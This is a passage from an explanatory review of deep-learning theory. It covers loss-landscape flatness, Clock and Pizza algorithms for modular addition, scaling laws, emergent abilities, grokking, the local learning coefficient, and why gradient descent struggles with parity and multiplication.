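The copies of BERT had nearly equal accuracy, but not necessarily equal loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) made a more exact comparison in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained models to fill in a hidden word in artificial text. They had generated the text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. This minimum is above zero because the rules leave part of each sentence to chance.

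Researchers trained one Transformer with 235 million weights normally and another with an extra objective designed to make it less useful for later tasks without raising its loss. They then froze both models and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to identify parts of each sentence's grammatical structure.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
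|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row is a hypothetical model whose internal activity consists of the correct probabilities for the hidden words. It has the lowest possible loss but the worst results on both tasks. A simple classifier can recover less of the grammar from these probabilities than from the internal activity of a normally trained network.

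Ordinary training seems to favour the more useful networks. Further training after the loss had levelled off still improved accuracy on the later tasks. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points on the three kinds of artificial text. In these comparisons, the more useful models were at flatter points, meaning that the eigenvalues of the Hessian had a smaller sum. On a third grammar task, the normal model had a sum of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the deliberately damaged one.

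Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the drift towards flatness. Each hidden word is partly random, so the gradient from a single sentence is usually not zero even at a minimum, and SGD keeps moving the weights. At a minimum of this loss, the covariance matrix of the gradient noise equals the Hessian, so the noise is strongest in the directions of highest curvature. They proved that, with a very small learning rate, SGD moves along the minima towards points where the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is smaller. The proof assumes that the minima form a smooth, connected surface.

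They also proved a link between flatness and useful features in a small artificial language. Each sentence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and one bracket is hidden. A network can reach zero loss by counting the visible brackets and filling in the missing kind, or by combining many random features. The flattest solution counts brackets, so it can also measure the imbalance in strings that break the rule. The network in this proof has no biases, which may matter because Wen, Li and Ma found on another task that memorising networks can be among the flattest when the hidden layer has biases.

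This evidence strongly supports the narrow claim that pretraining loss does not determine how useful a model's features are. It is a weaker guide to current language models. One of the two main networks was deliberately damaged, and Liu and colleagues say that getting this close to the lowest possible loss on real, large-scale text takes too much computation.

### Two ways to add around a clock

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, looked for differences in the algorithms that networks learn. They trained small Transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock (10 + 3 = 1), but with 59 numbers instead of 12. They studied networks that reached 100% accuracy on sums held out of training.

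Many of the networks place the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59

and k is a whole number that sets the spacing. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways of using such a circle, which are easier to follow with 12 numbers.

- The Clock algorithm adds angles. The number 1 is at 30 degrees and 3 is at 90, so their sum is at 120 degrees, which is 4. Working out the new position requires multiplying coordinates. Attention, the part of a Transformer that controls how information from different inputs is combined, can do this.
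- The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers. For 1 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 60 degrees, and for 7 and 9 it lies at 240 degrees. Both pairs add up to 4, and both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite pizza slices. Identifying the right pair takes only absolute values, which ReLUs can easily compute.

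The Pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. This weakness shows in the score that each algorithm gives to a possible answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the second formula is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. A network can compensate by using several circles with different spacings, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

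Zhong and colleagues tested this on a network whose attention they fixed so that it could not multiply in the usual way. Its accuracy fell to 32.8% with only one of its circles left, and was 91.4% with three. When they isolated single circles, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. A standard Transformer still had 100% accuracy with three circles, and its scores for correct answers did not clearly depend on the distance between the two numbers.

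They then varied the strength of the attention between these two extremes. Stronger attention led to Clock-like networks, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. This is a less direct test than the one on BERT, because changing the attention changes the architecture and therefore the landscape.

The two algorithms also describe only some of the successful networks. By a strict criterion, 34% of the one-layer Transformers with perfect accuracy placed the numbers on circles, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Zhong and colleagues left the other networks' methods for future study.

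McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both are versions of a single method similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how several remainders, each of which narrows down the possibilities, can together identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

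Each neuron in the networks responds to a group of neighboring answers on one circle, and neurons for several circles together single out the right answer. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of circles needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. They found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. They compare the networks to two programs that run the same search procedure but store their data differently.

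Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went further and concluded that the Clock does not occur naturally. They assumed that the input to each neuron in the first hidden layer is the sum of one wave that depends on a and one that depends on b, and that training treats a and b alike. They proved that under these assumptions the inputs together form either the Pizza's disc or a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and cannot form the Clock's circle.

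They compared 703 networks and found that those with fixed attention and those with trainable attention were almost the same at this stage. They also examined two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. Both contained a disc, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of the variation in each. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus instead.

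Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mainly compared the inputs to the hidden neurons, while Zhong and colleagues looked at the final scores and how they respond to small changes in each number's representation. In the fixed-attention network, the responses to the two numbers were 99% similar, compared with 33% in the standard Transformer. Two networks can differ in this way even if both have a disc-shaped representation in the middle.

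The disagreement is partly about what counts as the same algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put the torus and the disc in one family because one way of flattening the torus produces the disc. But the disc, unlike the torus, works less well for opposite numbers, so a researcher who wants to know where a network might fail would have reason to classify them separately. Both groups had to look inside the networks because accuracy could not settle these questions.

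### The same picture from different parts

The copies of BERT behaved differently on unusual sentences. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that agree on every input that matters, so their outputs can't reveal a difference between them. Each network draws one picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on all the pixels shows all of its behaviour. Each hidden neuron's activations can be displayed as a picture in the same way.

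One of the networks, which draws a skull, comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues converted it to a standard layered form without changing what it computes, then used SGD to train a second network to draw the same skull. The two networks produce matching pictures, but the activations of their hidden units, viewed as pictures, are very different.

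"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" describes the SGD network as "fractured", because it builds one concept several times in separate pieces, and "entangled", because parts that should be independent affect each other. A symmetrical face shows what fracture means. A network can compute each pixel's distance from the vertical midline and use it to draw both eyes, or it can draw each eye separately. The faces are identical, but changing one weight could widen both eyes in the first network and only one in the second.

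When Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights, the evolved networks were much better at producing meaningful variations of their pictures. The two skull networks therefore have the same loss but different surroundings in weight space, which would matter for further training because it has to move through those surroundings. Kumar and colleagues also suspect that fractured networks generalise poorly where training data are sparse, because a principle learned in one context may not carry over to another.

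The comparison does not show that SGD itself causes the fracturing. The evolved network grew out of simpler ones without a fixed target, while the SGD network had a fixed architecture and a single target from the start. Kumar and colleagues think the fixed target may be the cause, and expect that evolving networks toward a fixed target would often fracture them too. The networks are tiny and use unusual functions such as sine waves. The claim that large language models have the same problem is a conjecture.

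### How alike separately trained networks become

Other evidence suggests that trained networks vary less than these cases imply. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that turn the same random noise into almost identical pictures. They also review many studies in which networks with different starting weights, architectures or training objectives represented inputs similarly. Even models trained on text and models trained on images have similar representations. In 2024 Huh and colleagues found that this similarity between text and image models grows as the language models get larger and better, and argued that networks are converging on a shared "Platonic" representation.

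The most natural explanation for networks converging on similar representations is that the data have a structure that any good model has to capture. Training may also contribute, since the implicit bias of SGD provably leads to similar representations in deep linear networks. If networks do converge, we could infer more about their internals from low loss than the comparisons above suggest.

How much the networks converge depends on how one measures similarity, as Gröger and others showed in 2026. For example, suppose two networks each arrange eight words along a line.

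| | cat | lion | dog | wolf | car | lorry | boat | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 100 | 101 | 103 | 104 |
| Second network | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 100 | 103 | 101 | 104 |

The correlation between the two rows is above 0.999, because both networks place animals far from vehicles. But none of the eight words has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. For example, the nearest neighbour of "cat" is "lion" in the first network and "dog" in the second.

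The open problems that Simon and colleagues list for the field include how to measure similarity and which networks converge. A high average similarity would not rule out the differences that McCoy and colleagues found. Their copies of BERT agreed on most ordinary sentences, but differed in accuracy by up to 66 percentage points on sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

### Whether a theory of training can explain a particular network

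These results bear on a dispute about what a theory of deep learning could achieve. Simon and colleagues describe learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology. They do not expect learning mechanics to replace mechanistic interpretability, partly because meaning is hard to capture in equations. For example, nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it.

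They expect a theory of training to help interpretability research in two ways. It could show when researchers are right to make two common assumptions, that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's internal activity and that a mechanism occupies an identifiable part of the network. It could also explain how a mechanism forms, much as evolution explains why an animal has the organs it has. Convergence would make this easier, because a mechanism that many different networks share should depend only on what those networks have in common.

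Critics reply that learning mechanics is not meant to find the algorithm in any particular network, so nobody could use it to check whether a given model is safe. They add that, apart from rules for adjusting settings such as the learning rate, it has mostly explained results people already knew.

The 100 copies of BERT support the critics' first point. They had the same architecture, data and training method, but their accuracy on the swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. A perfect theory of averages might predict that average and range, but a company that uses one copy needs to know how accurate that copy is, and has to examine it to find out.

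Predicting the range would still be useful, because the company could use the prediction to decide how many copies to train and whether changing the data would help. The theory also has some bearing on individual networks. Simon and colleagues mention methods based on the neural tangent kernel that trace a model's outputs back to its training data, though these methods do not show how the network computed the outputs.

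Modular addition is the best example so far of theory and interpretability working together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that the first hidden layer can take only two shapes, and hundreds of networks matched this result. The proof also challenged an interpretation based on close study of trained networks. However, it relies on the fact that the neurons' inputs are waves, which researchers learned by looking inside trained networks. Modular addition also has an exact formula, unlike recognising a dog or following the syntax of a sentence. For tasks like those, a theory of training could narrow down the algorithms a network might use, but researchers would still have to find the one it does use.

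## Smooth loss curves and sudden abilities

Of a network's average properties, researchers can best predict its loss on new data. Simon and colleagues explain that, within one family of architectures, a simple formula gives the final test loss from the number of weights, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws, and AI companies use them to plan expensive training runs from the results of cheap ones. A model's abilities are much harder to predict. Its loss can fall smoothly while its score on some task stays near zero and then rises suddenly.

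### The power law and its exponent

When data are the bottleneck, the scaling law is

L(D) = L∞ + A·D^(−α),

where D is the number of training tokens and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. A and α are constants, which researchers normally find by fitting the formula to finished runs. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. L∞ is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. Similar formulas apply when the number of weights or the amount of computation is the bottleneck.

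In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculated the exponent α as 0.185 for TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. With α = 0.185, ten times as much data removes 35% of the excess loss (the part above L∞), and halving the excess takes about 42 times as much data, compared with about 136 times as much when α = 0.141.

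Their calculation starts from two properties of the text. Seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, and with n tokens of context the remaining excess uncertainty is proportional to n^(−γ). The statistical link between two tokens also gets weaker with the distance n between them, in proportion to n^(−β). In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent links of size D^(−1/2), so a model can detect real links only up to the distance at which n^(−β) equals D^(−1/2). That distance is D^(1/(2β)). Putting it into the formula for the uncertainty gives

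α = γ/(2β).

For TinyStories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88. With these values, ten times as much data lets a model use about 3.7 times as much context, which is the main way more data lowers the loss.

The predicted exponents matched the loss curves of small Transformers. But Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ mainly from the losses of trained models, so they did not derive the exponent from the text alone. They also assumed that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach well, which they expect to be false for shallow networks. In their tests, that reach was only a few tens of tokens, while leading models accept 100,000 or more. Simon and colleagues cite this work as progress but say no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic models.

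This derivation doesn't use the shape of the landscape. A scaling law compares the losses that training reaches on many different landscapes, one for each combination of network and dataset.

### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, where the score jumped. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's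 PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion weights and no major change of architecture.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many such jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as right only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

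| Probability that a token is right | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising p, the probability of getting each token right, from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 percentage points to the score for whole answers, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 49. The average number of wrong tokens, however, falls in proportion to the gain in p. Small tests make the jump look even sharper, because a model with p = 0.5 would usually get none of 100 questions right and appear to have no ability.

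Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens, the jump turned into steady improvement. When they kept the strict rule but used far more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Many of the reported jumps came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. They found that over 92% of the jumps there appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct. They also produced similar jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

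Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. They doubted that a lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks. They also could not use the loss to predict where a jump would occur.

The reply is convincing about the shape of many curves, but the jumps still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum gets little from a model that has eight digits out of ten right. The reply does provide a way to forecast the jump, which is to predict p, the probability of getting each digit right, for larger models and then raise it to the tenth power. This works only if p is predictable for the task.

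### From the loss to a test score

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces a further problem with multiple-choice tests to the probability that models give the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and the only wrong choice 0.1, with the rest going to text that is not among the choices. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 0.4 and the wrong one 0.45. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 0.92 instead of 1.61, but it gets the question wrong.

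One study examined five families of models on twelve tests. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between training computation and the log of the probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers divided that probability by the total probability of the available choices, the share of questions with a correlation that high fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

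The Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer, did not restore predictability. This qualifies the 2023 paper's finding that switching to the Brier score removed the jumps in one model family's performance. A smoother score can make an average curve look less abrupt without making results on individual questions predictable. To predict those results, researchers would also need to know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with scale.

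### What later work has settled

Scoring rules cause many jumps in ability, but not all of them. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a Transformer can solve at a given level of difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Changing the scoring rule would not let a Transformer with fewer layers solve it. Anyone who knew how many layers the task needs could easily predict this jump, but nobody knows how many layers most abilities need.

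Random variation between training runs can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on small models of various sizes that learned addition. Models of the same size differed only in their random seeds, yet at many sizes their scores on numbers longer than those in training fell into two clusters, one high and one low. A researcher who trains one model of each size may see a sudden breakthrough when a run lands in the high cluster, while another researcher with different seeds may see smooth progress. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others.

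Smooth trends in task performance are less common than the loss curves might suggest. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance closely followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend, and on some tasks larger models do worse than smaller ones.

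The loss is more useful as a measure of a model's progress in training. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports 2025 results showing that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, whatever their size, architecture or training settings, as long as they learned from the same data. The models of Liu, Xie and colleagues in the previous section are an artificial exception. The copies of BERT are better evidence that the rule may fail on unusual inputs.

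Several groups have tried to turn this into forecasts. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that performance on a task becomes predictable only once the pretraining loss falls below a threshold. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) mentions another 2024 approach, which fine-tunes smaller models on a task to shift the point at which the ability appears. Both approaches need a model that already shows signs of the ability. A company can use a scaling law to predict when its next model will reach a given loss, but not what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has reached before.

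### Grokking

Abilities can also appear suddenly within a single training run. Power and colleagues described the clearest case in 2022 and called it grokking. A small network first gets every training example right while doing little better than guessing on new ones. After much more training, its accuracy on new examples rises quickly to nearly 100%.

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens during this delay inside a small Transformer trained on modular addition, the clock arithmetic of the previous section. They analysed the finished network and found that it represented numbers as waves and combined the waves to add them. They then measured how much of this mechanism was present at each saved checkpoint, and found that it had grown gradually while test accuracy was still flat. During that time the network also still contained memorised answers, which interfered when it was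 given new sums. Test accuracy jumped as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

A made-up example shows how gradual growth can have a sudden effect. Suppose that, on new sums, the memorised part of the network adds 5 to the score of some wrong answer, and the general mechanism adds g to the score of the right one. As g grows from 0, the network gets every new sum wrong until g passes 5, and then it gets them all right.

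The measures that Nanda and colleagues used changed before the ability appeared. But they could define those measures only because they had already worked out how a trained network performed the task. Someone could use them to monitor another network learning modular addition, but not to watch for an ability that no model has yet.

### Minima that the Hessian cannot describe

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory suggests a measure that needs no such knowledge. It deals with degenerate minima, where some small changes to the weights affect the loss unusually weakly or not at all. The Hessian describes these minima poorly. For example, L = x² and L = x⁴ both have their minimum at x = 0, but the second derivative there is 2 for x² and 0 for x⁴. It is also 0 for a weight that does not affect the loss at all, so the Hessian does not distinguish x⁴ from an unused weight.

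The theory instead measures how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the allowed loss, ε, decreases. The loss x² is at most ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), and x⁴ is at most ε on one of length 2ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. The exponent, here ½ or ¼, is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Contributions from independent weights add up, so the LLC of x² + y⁴ + z⁴ is ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1. An unused weight contributes 0. In general, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^LLC, and a lower LLC means a more degenerate minimum.

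The LLC does not measure sharpness. The curve 100x² is much steeper than x² but has the same LLC, because the factor of 100 shortens the interval without changing the exponent. In the two-weight example, the LLC is ½ at every minimum, so the rescaling that can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one does not change the LLC.

Watanabe's theory links the LLC to learning through a formula for a Bayesian learner, which considers all settings of the weights at once and favours those that fit the data. With n training examples, such a learner concentrates on the region of weights with the lowest value of approximately

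n × loss + LLC × ln n.

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.30 and an LLC of 2, while region B has a loss of 0.29 and an LLC of 4. With 100 examples, the formula gives about 39 for A and 47 for B, so the learner prefers the simpler region A, which is a form of simplicity bias. With 10,000 examples, it gives about 3,018 for A and 2,937 for B, so the learner prefers B. The preference switches abruptly at around 1,460 examples, even though the formula changes smoothly.

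*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives an example of such a pair in a tiny network that compresses six features into two numbers. One solution arranges five features as a pentagon and ignores the sixth, with a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with a loss of 0.048 and an LLC of 8.5. SGD also moves suddenly between solutions in this network, but it follows a single setting of the weights and is not a Bayesian learner. For larger networks, the formula is only an analogy.

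### Tracking the coefficient through training

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a large network exactly. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced a way to estimate it. The method repeatedly makes random changes to the weights, while pulling them back towards their original values, and measures how much the loss rises on average. A smaller rise gives a lower estimate.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) at saved checkpoints of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

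| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common short phrases, using the positions of tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Attention to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it there |

They found no significant change in the fifth and last stage. Runs with other random seeds had similar stages. A second, smaller Transformer learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. The LLC again showed stages, but measures based on the Hessian did not show them clearly.

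This is a success for the geometric approach, because the LLC curve pointed to changes in the model without anyone specifying what to look for. But Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries between stages only after the run had finished, by smoothing the curve and finding its flat parts. The stages only roughly coincided with the changes, and the experiments did not test whether one caused the other. Nobody could have predicted from the curve at step 6,000 that induction heads would form. The LLC also fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, whereas in the usual account of the theory, training moves towards solutions with a higher LLC. Hoogland and colleagues call explaining such falls an open problem.

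### A change that comes first

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tested whether geometric measures change before an ability appears. The Transformers had 405,000 to 151 million weights and were trained on eight tasks, including copying, sorting and multiplication. A task counted as learned once accuracy had stayed at 50% or above for three checkpoints in a row.

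Billa measured the LLC only in the smallest model, where it showed no distinct change before a task was learned. It peaked at about step 400 and then declined steadily. Billa also cites work by Cullen and colleagues on grokking, in which the LLC followed the transition but did not predict it. Sharpness changed before the hard tasks were learned, but it swung so widely between checkpoints that it would be little use as a warning.

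Billa recommends a measure called RankMe, which describes the network's internal activity and not the loss landscape. It is roughly the number of independent directions in which that activity varies from one example to another, so activity spread evenly over two directions has a RankMe of 2. In every model and for every task, RankMe fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps or so and then recovered. At every model size, this fall came before the model learned the medium versions of addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. The smallest model, for example, took between 5,700 and 6,900 steps to learn them. Models learned the easy tasks so early that there was often no gap between the fall and the learning.

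But a fall that always happens near the start of training will come before anything the model learns later, whether or not the two are connected. The LLC's peak at step 400 also came before models learned the hard tasks, but Billa does not count it as a warning. RankMe did not predict the order in which models learned those tasks.

Billa also presents evidence that a simple classifier could often read the right output from the network's internal activity before the network could produce it. Just before the smallest model learned to copy five tokens, the classifier got 81% of tokens right, while the model copied no sequence correctly. Part of this gap arises because the classifier was scored by token and the model by whole sequence. If errors were independent, 81% accuracy per token would mean getting only about 35% of whole sequences right. The classifier had also trained on the right answers,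 so its success shows that the information was present but not that the network was about to use it.

The most informative test used Pythia, a family of open language models, on puzzles that require ordering things by logical deduction. In the model with 2.8 billion weights, RankMe reached its lowest point at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was still zero at step 10,000, then reached 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. Billa treats the recovery as a warning that came about 49,000 steps early. But RankMe fell and recovered in the same way in the model with 410 million weights, whose accuracy never got above 28% and later dropped to 4%. Billa writes that RankMe can show whether an ability is coming, though not when, and the smaller model is evidence against even that. A useful forecast would have to distinguish these two runs before their accuracies diverged,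 and neither RankMe nor the LLC has done so.

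## Arguments that training cannot produce certain abilities

Nobody can yet forecast when training will produce a new ability, but some researchers argue that it will never produce certain ones. Some say gradient descent gets stuck before it reaches a solution, even if one exists. Others say any learning method would take impossibly long to find one. Still others say training only fits a curve to data, and a fitted curve can never reason or handle anything really new.

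The old objection that networks would get stuck in bad local minima belongs to the first group. It was wrong about large networks, which seldom do. Gradient descent does fail on some simple tasks, but local minima have little to do with the clearest example.

### Parity

In the parity task, the input is a string of bits, and the answer is −1 if a secret subset of them contains an odd number of 1s and 1 otherwise. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) chose subsets at random and trained networks on examples. Each network had one hidden layer with ten times as many ReLUs as input bits, which is enough to represent every parity function. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the number of bits grew. With about 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

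The examples contain plenty of information about the subset, but very little of it reaches the gradient. Each example gives an equation about which bits belong to the subset, and with 30 bits, solving the equations from 40 random examples almost always identifies the subset.

To see why, take half the squared error as the loss. Let p be the network's output for an input, h the right answer, and g the rate at which the output changes with one particular weight. That weight's entry in the gradient is the average of (p − h)g over all inputs, which equals

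avg(pg) − avg(hg).

Only the second term depends on the target, and it measures how well g correlates with h. Any two parity functions agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and g cannot correlate strongly with many of them at once. Adding up over all the parity functions h gives

Σ avg(hg)² = avg(g²).

Thirty bits have 2^30 subsets, so about a billion functions share this total. For a typical target, the informative part of the gradient is only about 1/33,000 of the typical size of g. Detecting it above the sampling noise takes roughly a billion examples per step, as many as there are possible inputs.

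Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, for any architecture, the variance of the gradient across the possible targets is at most G²/2^d, where d is the number of bits and G² bounds the average squared length of the output's own gradient. At any given point in the landscape, the slope is therefore practically the same for nearly all targets, even though a perfect fit exists for each one. Making the network deeper or wider does not solve this problem. They write that the failures do not seem to come from local minima or saddle points.

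The result requires the subset to be random, because a suitable recurrent network can learn a parity function that its designers know in advance, such as the parity of all the bits. The proof also covers only gradients averaged over the data. The gradient for a single example still depends on that example's answer, and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD can exploit this. With small enough batches and carefully constructed starting weights, SGD learns parities in polynomial time, even though the starting weights contain no information about the secret subset. Engineers start training very differently, but the claim that gradient methods cannot learn parity is still too strong.

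### Adding the intermediate steps

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested networks on a version of parity with natural intermediate steps. Each input was k small pictures, each showing a line, and the answer depended on whether the number of lines sloping downwards was odd or even. They trained some networks only on the final answer and others also on the slope of each line. The second group learned much faster, and the gap grew rapidly with k. For large k, the networks trained only on the final answer made no visible progress in 20,000 training steps, compared with 2,500 steps for the others.

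*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that intermediate labels make parity itself learnable. If the secret subset is bits 3, 8, 21 and 26, the network could first learn the parity of bits 3 and 8, then that of bits 21 and 26, and then combine the two results. Each step involves only two values. There are 435 pairs among 30 bits, so for a single pair, the bound on the gradient's variance has 435 in its denominator instead of a billion. The number of training steps needed then grows only polynomially with the number of bits.

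In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) extended this to a one-layer Transformer. This model learns parity in a single gradient update if the loss includes the intermediate parities and the model is given the correct earlier steps while it learns each new one. It can also learn efficiently from steps it generates itself if it can use additional data to check them. They also proved that gradient training needs many updates if the loss includes no intermediate steps.

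To write the intermediate labels for parity, someone must already know the secret subset, so these proofs do not show that a network could discover the subset unaided. But for many tasks people care about, the steps are already known, and textbooks contain many worked solutions.

### Multiplication

Multiplication is one of those tasks. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer Transformer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. The model wrote its answers starting from the last digit. It got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the whole answers. A 12-layer Transformer did no better.

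The middle digits were the hardest to learn because they depend on the most products. In 8331 × 5015, the fourth digit from the right needs 1 × 5, 3 × 0, 3 × 1 and 8 × 5, which add up to 48. A carry of 1 from the digit to its right makes 49, so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 4. The network quickly learned the first, second and last digits it wrote, and later learned the third. It never learned the other four, whose loss stayed level even though they were the only digits still producing much of a gradient.

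Bai and colleagues found two ways to get the same two-layer architecture past this point. In the first, they started with training examples that included the written working and removed eight tokens of it after each pass through the data. By the end, the examples contained only the question and the answer, and the network got every test product right. In the second, they added a term to the loss that rewarded the network for representing the running sum (49 in the example) as well as the digit. This network was trained without any written working and reached 99% accuracy.

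They also examined the network that had learned from written-out steps. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved those needed for the next digit. In the network that failed, the middle digits of the answer did not respond properly to the digits they depend on.

So a good setting of the weights existed, but ordinary training did not reach it. Bai and colleagues say that the network got stuck in a local optimum. The flat loss curve is consistent with this, but they did not measure the curvature, so the network may instead have been on a plateau or near a saddle. Their claim that scale does not help also needs qualifying, because they cite an earlier model with 2 billion weights that levelled off at 95% accuracy after fine-tuning, far above 1%.

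Some researchers attribute networks' failure to learn integer multiplication to the difficulty of learning links between distant digits. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, replies that these digits are distant only because they are written in a row. Wei writes the numbers in binary and arranges the products of all pairs of digits in a grid. Long multiplication then needs only steps in which each cell interacts with its neighbours. A network with 321 weights learned these steps in about 15 seconds from numbers of two to six bits. Applied repeatedly, it correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers, up to 4,096 bits long.

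Wei's design gave the network a lot of help, because the grid already contains the pairwise products and the training data include the correct next state at every step. Even so, the Transformers Wei tried failed on larger grids. They predicted single steps perfectly in training but lost accuracy when they had to repeat them. The architecture, the way the numbers are presented and the training signal all affect whether a network learns to multiply, so a failure with one combination is weak evidence about the others.

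### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

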